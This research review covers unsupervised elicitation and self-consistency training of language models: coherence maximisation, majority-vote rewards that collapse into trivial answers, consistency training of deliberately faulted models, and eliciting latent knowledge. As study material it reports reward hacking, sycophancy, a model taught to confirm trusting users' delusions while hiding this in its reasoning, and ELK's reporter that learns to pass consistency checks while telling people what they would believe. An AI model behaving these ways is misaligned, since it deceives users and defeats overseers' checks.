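Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked how much of the method was necessary. They had models label data without any examples, removed the contradictions, and fine-tuned the models on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels for mathematics and helpfulness. They had more success on the misconceptions with bootstrapping, in which a model's labels from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt. Because several simple methods come close to the correct labels on these tests, doing so is weaker evidence for any one method than it first appears.

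The benchmark's own answer key may also explain some of the 90.9% result on misconceptions. Each question in that benchmark comes with several possible answers. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule allows two answers to have the same label only if they are both true or both false. Nobody can check this without the answer key, so the rule is not a constraint in the sense used here. In their example, the question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government, and all the answers have the same correct label. If the model correctly labels one of them false, the rule makes it label the others false too.

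Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results with the published code and the same settings. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without the correct labels, there is no reliable way to tell when accuracy starts to fall and the search should stop.

More data did not solve the problem. With much larger training sets, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, but most of the simple label-free methods either did not improve or fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run internal coherence maximisation on these larger sets because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

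### When something else is more salient

All these tests used data with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, no feature more prominent than truth, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time. They tested probes and prompting methods, including bootstrapping, on Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They did not test internal coherence maximisation, but bootstrapping had produced labels about as accurate as those from that method.

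In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues gave a model a mathematics problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a misleading feature to one of them at random. Adding a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the answers lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense by less than two. They suggest that a professor's agreement is more salient to the model than grammar.

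In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Except for ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores of many directions, every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The ensembles were less successful with online comments, where most methods found toxicity at least as readily as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

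Truth can also be hard to find when nearly everything in the training data is true. Subtracting the average activations prevents a contrast-consistent probe from answering "Yes" to every training question, even if "Yes" is always right. As one would expect, the probes did worse when all the mathematical solutions in training were correct. Surprisingly, they did about as well as usual, or better, when all were incorrect.

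In a more realistic test, Canavan and colleagues used the methods to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. They measured the probability that a method ranks a safe example above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. No label-free method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

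In the last experiment, half the claims were mathematical solutions and half were political opinions with no correct answer. An ideal method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the mathematics. For a method equally confident about both kinds of claim, 50% of the variation would come from the mathematics. The figure was below 60% for every method that did not use correct labels for the task, including some that could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well.

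Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe what happened in two of these cases. Some methods learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Both sets of labels are coherent, and a supervisor who saw only the confidence scores could not have distinguished them from labels based on the model's knowledge of mathematics.

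### Pretraining as supervision

The fullest reply to such results is that no one proposes to use consistency in a vacuum. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With its sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to write the set down using a code suited to the model, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

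This is a stronger notion than satisfying constraints. A conspiracy theory may not contradict itself, but it conflicts with a great deal of text from pretraining, so the model should find it improbable. The rules of probability make this more precise:

log P(answers | pretraining data) = log P(answers and pretraining data) − log P(pretraining data)

The last term doesn't depend on the answers, so the most coherent answers are those with the highest joint probability with the pretraining data. The pretraining data therefore act somewhat like a huge set of labelled examples. Internal coherence maximisation optimises a quantity closely related to χ, in which each label depends on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

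Coherence in this sense can still differ from accuracy, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Qiu and colleagues give an example about sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Otherwise, the burger has mustard or "other" and the fries have ketchup or "other", and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, but it has only a 30% chance of being right for either food, while mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a 35% chance. So mayonnaise on both is the pair most likely to be entirely right, but choosing mustard and ketchup gets more answers right on average.

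### What the theory proves

Qiu and colleagues prove two main results about accuracy. Suppose a supervisor knows the correct answers to N questions, drawn at random from the full set. Let L be the length in bits of a set of answers. Then, with probability 1 − δ, all possible sets of answers satisfy

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N known ones| ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

So answers that have a short description and are right on the known questions are likely to be right on the others. The second result applies to methods that reward accuracy on the known answers and penalise long descriptions. A particular lower bound on such a method's accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution the true answers come from. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution.

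They are careful not to overstate this result. A method that maximises a lower bound may not be the best in practice, and their result applies to the worst cases, which are rare. They have not compared their method with other ways of preferring simple answers. The first bound is also loose. If the model gives each answer a typical probability of 90% after seeing the others, the description takes about 0.15 bits per question. Guaranteeing that the two accuracies differ by at most ten percentage points would then require about fifteen times as many known answers as there are questions.

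More importantly, both results assume that the supervisor has known answers from the same set of questions, which constraint-only supervision does not provide. For coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence under a pretrained model is eventually equivalent to training with known answers and a penalty on length, if the number of new questions is chosen correctly. Their argument relies on two unproved approximations: that the total training loss grows in proportion to the amount of data and the accuracy, and that certain averages converge as the number of questions increases.

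The theorem requires a prior close to the distribution of true answers, but pretraining produces one close to the distribution of what people write. The two distributions are nearly the same for a question like the capital of France, but they may be very different for questions that most writers get wrong.

Qiu and colleagues agree that the method can fail. They state that the prior needn't be fully truthful, but that the true set of answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior, or the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Without known answers, even this condition doesn't ensure success. For example, a model might give one false set of answers a probability of 0.5, the true set 0.4, and another false set 0.1. The true set then takes 1.32 bits and the average is 1.36 bits, so the condition holds, but the most coherent set is still the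 first one, which is false.

### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues look for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the model answer it again given its other answers. They tried this with a small Llama model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on new problems. Their main evidence that coherence can improve accuracy without labels is this result and a test in which a small model's coherence scores separated honest solutions from deliberately false ones.

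Accuracy was somewhat less stable than the averages suggest. It peaked at widely different points across runs, after about 20 rounds on average, and the peaks averaged 45.9%. Much of the gain was lost by the end. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow and inaccurate pattern, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original model to limit the collapse.

Another experiment shows how coherence can increase without any relation to truth. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, and the answers as a whole were more coherent than before. The explanation of photosynthesis, for example, had become an invitation to explore "the remarkable, infinite creativity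 of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style rather than accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the setting where the effect was clearest.

Qiu and colleagues describe two ways the search for coherence can go too far. If the prior differs slightly from what the supervisor wants, they expect accuracy to fall only a little, but the harm to other goals, such as readable answers, can be unlimited. If the new questions greatly outnumber the relevant examples in pretraining, the harm to accuracy can also be unlimited. They recommend stopping early, using fewer questions or making the search less strict. Finding the right setting requires measuring accuracy, which again requires known answers.

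### Where the prior is silent or mistaken

The reply is strongest where pretraining contains the right answer in some form but human judges don't know it. The task with blog posts is a good example. Authors' own descriptions of themselves are common in online text, so a model can learn patterns that the annotators could not see. Consistency then helps it to apply these patterns more reliably. (The improvement may be smaller than reported, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by simply asking the same kind of model.)

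Coherence cannot identify the true answers if the model's prior favors no answers over others. Suppose a model has no information about n yes-or-no questions and finds all 2ⁿ sets of answers equally probable. Every set, including the true one, then takes n bits to describe. In practice the prior is rarely so neutral, and even a slight bias will steer the search. In the test with political opinions, the bias was toward liberal answers. On a question about unknown physics, it might be toward whichever theory is most common in textbooks.

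Human mistakes are a more complicated case. Internal coherence maximisation did very well on the benchmark of common misconceptions, despite the many false claims in pretraining data. Even if the leak had no effect, this result doesn't settle the question, because people have already corrected these mistakes in writing. Pretraining data contain both the myth and the explanation of why it is false, and the explanation usually fits better with everything else. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that the same methods may fail where a human belief is salient, consistent and wrong.

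The history of stomach ulcers shows that consistent beliefs can be false. In the 1970s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused ulcers, and that bacteria could hardly survive in the stomach. These beliefs supported each other and fit the fact that acid-reducing drugs brought relief. For a language model trained on the medical literature of the time, the true answer, that a bacterium causes most ulcers, would probably have had a low coherence score. More careful reasoning about the same texts might have raised some doubts, but it could not have supplied the missing evidence.

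Qiu and colleagues respond to such cases by pointing out, as BonJour did in defence of coherentism, that false systems of belief usually come into conflict with new observations. But those observations have to come from outside the model. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the cause of ulcers by finding bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, not by making the medical literature more consistent.

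## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Internal coherence maximisation fixes its set of labels before a model is trained on them. A majority-vote reward takes its labels from the model during training, so each change to the model can change which answers earn the reward. In mathematics, training on this reward often improves a model about as much as training on the correct answers does. But if training on a large set of problems continues long enough, the model tends to give the same answer to every problem.

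### One round of voting

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take 16 mathematics problems and have the model write 32 solutions to each, with enough randomness that the solutions differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and find the most common answer to each problem.
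3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it ends in the most common answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model once, so that solutions with an above-average reward become more probable and the others less probable. Then start again with the adjusted model and new problems.

Suppose 12 of the 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 44, and no other answer is as common. Those 12 each get a reward of 1 and the other 20 get 0, so the average reward is 12/32, or 0.375. The 12 solutions score about 0.6 above the average and become more probable, while the other 20 score about 0.4 below it and become less probable. If all 32 solutions agree, they all get the same reward, and the problem has no further effect on the model.

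The method works as long as the vote is right more often than a single solution, which is usually the case in mathematics. The constraint is that two answers to the same problem must match. It doesn't restrict how answers to different problems relate, so a model can satisfy it by consistently giving any answer to each problem. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so for 30 AIME problems, 1,000³⁰ (10⁹⁰) sets of answers would earn full reward, and only one of them is correct.

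### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues used three sets of training problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME papers, and about 17,400 competition problems from a harder set called DAPO. They tested the model on recent competition problems outside these sets. At its best, training on votes roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, whichever set they used. It about matched training on correct answers with MATH and AIME, but with DAPO it reached about 75% of the accuracy that correct answers eventually produced.

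Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At the same moment, the reward jumped and the model's outputs suddenly moved away from those of the original model. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated words and the number 1. Its entire response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and the answer 1. Giving the same answer to every problem is a trivial solution, but Shafayat and colleagues point out that it is also optimal under this reward. Training on MATH collapsed too when it continued for more than two passes through the problems.

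Several changes delayed or prevented the collapse. One was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaked. Another was to train only on the third of the DAPO problems that the original model found easiest. A third was to take all the votes from the original model and keep them fixed. A model that drifts towards answering 1 then loses reward, because the votes no longer change with it. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.

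Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps, but it could still reason correctly. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain concentration with 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and again answered 0. Both solutions received full reward because the vote counts only final answers.

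Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra pretraining on mathematics improved reliably under this reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The researchers then trained the base version of that model on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on solutions with detailed reasoning. After this, it could learn from votes, which supports the view that the prior largely determines whether consistency helps.

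### What repeated voting does to one problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the effect on a single problem with a formula. Training of this kind usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference is the current model and the vote stays fixed, the best possible result multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

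p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Take β = 1, so that the multiplier is about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and various other answers share the remaining 0.25. Multiplying 0.40 by 2.72 gives 1.09. The total is now 1.09 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 1.69, and dividing by it gives 0.64 for the wrong answer and 0.21 for the right one. Repeating the calculation gives:

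| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The lead has grown from five percentage points to 89. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 if two conditions hold: the winner of the vote never changes, and each step makes the winner more probable. Actual training takes longer because each step moves only part of the way towards p′. The first condition requires a large number of solutions per vote. With the starting probabilities above, the right answer would still win about a third of votes with 32 solutions each, so chance can affect the outcome early in training.

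Their experiments on single problems used a related reward, based on a model's confidence in its own solution instead of agreement among several. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

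The theorem explains how a wrong majority can become permanent, but it does not predict the collapses. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy would rise to that of the original majority votes and stay there. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer gives most of those original answers, so the condition that the majority answer never changes must not have held.

He and colleagues tried to prevent this by tuning the batch size, the penalty, the number of solutions and the amount of randomness. Even with the most stable combination, training on DAPO collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training also collapsed when the model was rewarded for confidence. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution led to very short solutions, and two that favored low uncertainty per token led to repetitive text.

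How soon a model collapsed depended strongly on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. therefore suggest using the time to collapse to measure a model's prior with little compute.

### Wrong votes that cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that training a model on its own majority votes can turn a wrong majority into a right one, which could not happen if training on one problem had no effect on the others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on 134 hard problems, nearly all of them absent from the training data. The original model's vote was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 training steps, the vote was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as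 chance variation between samples would explain. Only 3 of the 68 votes that had been right became wrong.

The researchers attribute this to all problems sharing the same model parameters. Each problem contributes a change to those parameters, called a gradient, and a training step applies the sum. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct solution. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of these, because the influence of the other problems outweighed the wrong vote.

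Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes, G_vote, with the update that correct answers would give for the same solutions, G_true. They split the first into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s)·G_true + E

The number s is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage slows learning but doesn't change its direction. The remainder E, which is at right angles to G_true, is the misdirection. After 20 steps of training, s was 0.02, so the votes delivered 98% of the correct update. E was 24% as long as G_true, so the update's direction was off by 14 degrees.

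The size of E depends on whether the errors from different problems point in the same direction. If B gradients each have length 1, and ρ is the average cosine of the angle between two of them, the length of their sum is

√(B·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ))

At the start of training, ρ was about 0.022 for the gradients from correct answers on problems where the vote was right. For the errors it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. With B = 256, the formula gives a length of about 41 for ρ = 0.022 and 17 for ρ = 0.0004. As the batch grows, the length of the correct part becomes nearly proportional to the batch size, while the combined length of errors with no common direction grows only with the square root of their number, so the correct part eventually dominates even if many votes are wrong.

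Wilson and colleagues used deliberately false rewards to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their structure. They scored solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base against the correct answers, then flipped some of the scores between 0 and 1. They chose the flips either at random or by one rule for all problems, which marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as correct. The table shows how closely the direction of the expected update matched that of the correct one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one.

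| Share of scores flipped | Random flips | Flips by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. Majority voting scored about 7.5% of the solutions incorrectly, and its value was 0.997. Results for four other models were also close to 1.

The effect of random flips follows from a short calculation. If a score r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

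(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·r

Training subtracts the average score for the same problem from each score, so the constant ε cancels. If 30% of the scores are flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is only 40% as long.

Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance for non-random errors over full training runs. On a chosen share of problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were false, but Llama models' results got worse from the point where 50% were false. In mathematics, a Llama model fitted the false training answers almost as quickly as correct ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it was memorising answers rather than learning to solve problems.

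Wilson and colleagues stress that their equivalence is local, meaning it describes the next step from a given model, not where a long series of steps will lead. Twenty steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on 500 MATH problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors of successive steps were also slightly aligned, so over nine steps they added up a little faster than unrelated errors would have. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct updates.

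### Why training can still collapse

These results are compatible with the collapses, partly because Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems in all. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy on DAPO peaked. The models and problems were different, but by this rough comparison the first experiment ended at about the point where the second began to fail. Wilson and colleagues also did not analyse the stage after step 15, when their model's outputs became much more random.

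Batch size may have contributed. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the direction the correct gradients share outweighs the parts specific to each problem only in batches of more than about 40 to 70 problems. Errors would cancel less well in a batch of 16. But they can also cancel across steps, so small batches are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The more important difference is that a collapse involves shared errors. If the majority answer is wrongly 17 on one problem and 240 on another, the two mistakes have little in common. But if it is wrongly 1 on many problems, each reward for matching it makes the model more likely to answer 1 in general. A larger batch does not cancel such errors, and the next round of votes will contain more 1s. This account is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues measured how well the errors aligned only before any collapse.

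It does fit what happens with easier problems and smaller sets. On hard problems the model's answers are more scattered, so a default answer needs fewer votes to win, and Shafayat and colleagues found that training collapsed sooner on harder sets. They also trained on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer for each problem, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from, so training effectively stops before the model develops a general habit of giving the default answer.

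### Training models that already misbehave

A shared error can also be a habit, such as approving whatever a user proposes. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether consistency training strengthens such habits in the 108 models they had given a fault. They used seven methods, none of which uses a majority-vote reward. Three select answers, one by the model's confidence, one by a separate ranking model, and one by whether the answer stays the same in another format. Two have the model revise or grade its own answers. The last two train the model to react to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, one by comparing its outputs and the other by comparing its internal activations.

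The models had four kinds of fault. Some showed reward hacking, and some showed sycophancy. Some had emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples such as risky financial advice. Others had learned a spurious correlation, for instance between a restaurant review's mention of "ambiance" and its rating. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each fault, and the average change for the two methods that use misleading cues.

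| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change when matching activations | Change when matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

In the sycophancy test, a user proposed a wrong answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether it was right. The models had learned to confirm users' answers from examples in which the user was always correct. Earlier researchers had found that matching activations or outputs reduces sycophancy, but they used models that were usually not sycophantic without the misleading cue. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training copied the sycophancy.

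Their explanation is that consistency training preserves stable behaviour and removes behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from guessing the test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count. When a smaller and a larger model produced training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

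A control experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Africa and Mani trained some models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection, scoring or revision. Reward hacking still decreased in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so these improvements may not depend on consistency. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average in these runs, but it rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its drafts. This suggests that selection and revision caused the increase, although the difference from the control was statistically clear for only one method.

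The increase in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. It averaged 19.8 points in base Llama models but was close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions. On a separate test of harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, rising in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers planted the faults themselves, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently. They did not test models that deliberately hide their aims, but they expect that fault to be stable too.

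### False answers that depend on the question

Most of the collapses researchers have observed are trivial solutions, which a reader can spot from a few outputs. A rich fabrication, whose false answers vary with the question, would be much harder to notice. Some evidence suggests that majority voting can produce one, but that evidence comes mainly from small sets of problems.

He et al. chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the votes for these problems. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, and agreement was approaching 100%. The model did not collapse, and its results on two other sets of competition problems improved. A model that gave the same answer to every problem could not have improved in this way, so this one had probably settled on different wrong answers to different problems.

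Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *From the Inside Out*. They trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, once with votes and once with the correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes and soon reached its limit, and accuracy then levelled off at 22%. With the correct answers, accuracy reached 63%, which shows how well the model could learn these particular answers, not how well it could solve new problems. If agreement with votes was nearly complete, the model must have agreed with itself on a wrong answer to about three quarters of the problems. It cannot have given the same answer to all 30, because then it would not have got 22% right.

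In both experiments, many of the wrong answers were probably already the model's most common answers before training, and training removed the signs of uncertainty. In the worked example with β = 1, a supervisor who sampled the original model would see answers split 40 to 35 and know not to trust either. After three rounds, 93% of the samples would agree on the wrong answer, so a detector that looks for disagreement would find very little.

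These are still separate mistakes, not a false theory. A majority-vote reward does not require answers to different problems to fit together, so it cannot favour errors that support each other. The sycophantic models come closer to a false theory, because a single rule produces all their false answers, and each answer depends on what the user proposed. But Africa and Mani had deliberately given the models that rule, and consistency training only strengthened it.

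Reinforcement learning can teach a model false answers that depend on the input if it rewards them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows this with a reward for agreeing with other people. In simulated conversations, users asked Qwen3-30B-A3B whether some delusional idea was true. Summaries of past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving reasonable answers to sceptical ones.

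Training taught the model to confirm the delusions of trusting users and correct those of sceptical users. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned the difference. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's examples of the rewarded behaviour, a user suspects that new streetlights contain cameras to watch them. The response praises the user's intuition and supports it with a study and a precise percentage.

A model could not maximise that reward by treating every user alike, but it can maximise a majority-vote reward by answering 1 every time. This earns as much as any varied set of false answers. It is probably also easier to learn, which would explain why this trivial solution appears so often.

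## Does greater capability make consistent falsehood easier to keep up?

A model that answers 1 to every problem doesn't have to check its answers against each other. Varied false answers take more work, because each one has to fit the others. Some researchers expect this work to reveal that the answers are false. Others expect a capable model to do it easily or find a way to avoid it.

### The cost of a lie

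True answers about an event fit together without coordination because they all describe what happened. Someone who saw a car crash can answer each question from memory, but someone who invents one has to check every new answer against the earlier ones, without knowing which questions are still to come. Lawyers rely on this difference when they cross-examine a witness. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 499,500 for a thousand.

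In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built a similar assumption into debate, an oversight method in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, since a liar has to defend the whole story against an opponent who needs to find only one flaw.

Qiu and colleagues give a statistical version of the argument. A false mathematical solution has to avoid the true statements that would expose it, so it may look plausible by itself but improbable beside solutions to related problems. They also argue that making answers jointly plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. But in their own example of sauces for burgers and fries, the most coherent pair of answers was not the most accurate, so this can't hold in general.

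The argument that consistent lying takes extra work also assumes that the liar invents answers one at a time. A capable model could change a single premise and work out everything else from it, so that each false answer takes no more work than a true one. The forecasting model that overestimates battery research does this by mistake, and it never has to compare its forecasts to keep them consistent. The only difficulty is that the false premise must not conflict with anything a supervisor can observe.

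### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that could meet this condition. An AI controls a vault with a diamond inside. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A robber might put a fake picture in front of the camera, so a video of a safe diamond doesn't prove that the diamond is there. To predict such a video reliably, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. A second part, the reporter, reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answers.

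Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the planned actions and the video, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

If a robber hides the theft well enough, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

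Christiano and colleagues consider using consistency checks to distinguish the human simulator from the translator. Suppose a harmless-looking computer operation helps to disable the camera. Among plans that include it, the predictor expects tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence of the diamond in 1%, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the operation does will consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The translator's reports don't show this pattern, so penalising it would favour the translator.

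However, a reporter can learn to pass this check without translating anything:

1. It works out what the human simulator would answer.
2. It looks for patterns that the check would penalise.
3. It adjusts its answers to remove those patterns, while still accounting for every video.

Whether training would produce such a reporter depends partly on how much computation it needs, and greater capability may favour the false answers. The computation the human simulator needs depends on how detailed a person's picture of the world is, which stays the same as the AI improves, but the translator may need more as the predictor grows. If the predictor calculates in terms of atoms, for example, finding the diamond could mean examining an enormous number of them. To remove the suspicious patterns, the cheating reporter also needs to model the direction in which people's expectations are wrong. But a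 model twice the size of a person's model of the world might be enough for this, even if the predictor is a trillion times the size.

Christiano and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. The predictor has already done the reasoning, so the translator may be able to look up the result, while the simulator has to reason from the video again. A cheating reporter may also be unable to predict which of an enormous number of other cases a check will compare with the present one. Honest answers might then take the least computation to keep consistent. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would determine the truth by themselves. They call their argument "very far from watertight".

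The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another false reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick a possible world that fits the observations, then answers every question as if that world were the real one. Its answers about a given video never contradict one another or the video, so further questions about that video would not expose it.

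### Two provers in separate rooms

The theory of interactive proofs is about what a questioner with limited time can learn from a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. This is the extreme case of capability, so the theory's results don't depend on lying being difficult.

Suppose a map has four countries, and each borders the other three. Giving neighbouring countries different colours takes four colours, but a prover claims that three are enough. If the questioner has time to ask about only two countries, a single prover can always reply "red and blue" and pass.

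Suppose two provers are in separate rooms, and the questioner picks a country at random for each. The colours they give must match if the countries are the same and differ if they are not. Since neither prover knows the other's question, no strategy beats choosing a colour for every country beforehand. There are 16 possible pairs of questions. If the provers use the same list, two countries on it must share a colour, and they fail when asked about those two in either order. If they use different lists, they still fail on at least two pairs. They therefore fail at least one round in eight on average, and their chance of passing 20 rounds is at most 7%.

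With only four countries, the questioner could have asked about all of them. Separating the provers matters when a map has too many countries for that. If such a map had only one clash, a random question would rarely reveal it, so the full method asks the provers about an encoded version of the colouring, in which any clash affects many answers.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that questioning one prover can settle any problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer took. The same year, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that questioning two separated provers can settle problems whose solutions are exponentially long, such as colouring a map with more countries than anyone could list. Complexity theorists believe that the second class of problems is much larger.

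Two separated provers are more useful than one because a single prover can adapt each answer to all the questions so far, while separated provers must in effect answer from a complete list fixed in advance. But a false list may satisfy every check. Suppose three colours are enough for some map, and the questioner wants to know which colours the printer used. Two provers who both swap red and blue in their answers will pass every round. This doesn't affect the theorems, which are about whether a solution exists, but a supervisor usually wants to know which solution is true. Separate questioning would therefore tend to expose someone who invents a car crash one answer at a time, but not two reporters that answer from the same false account of the world.

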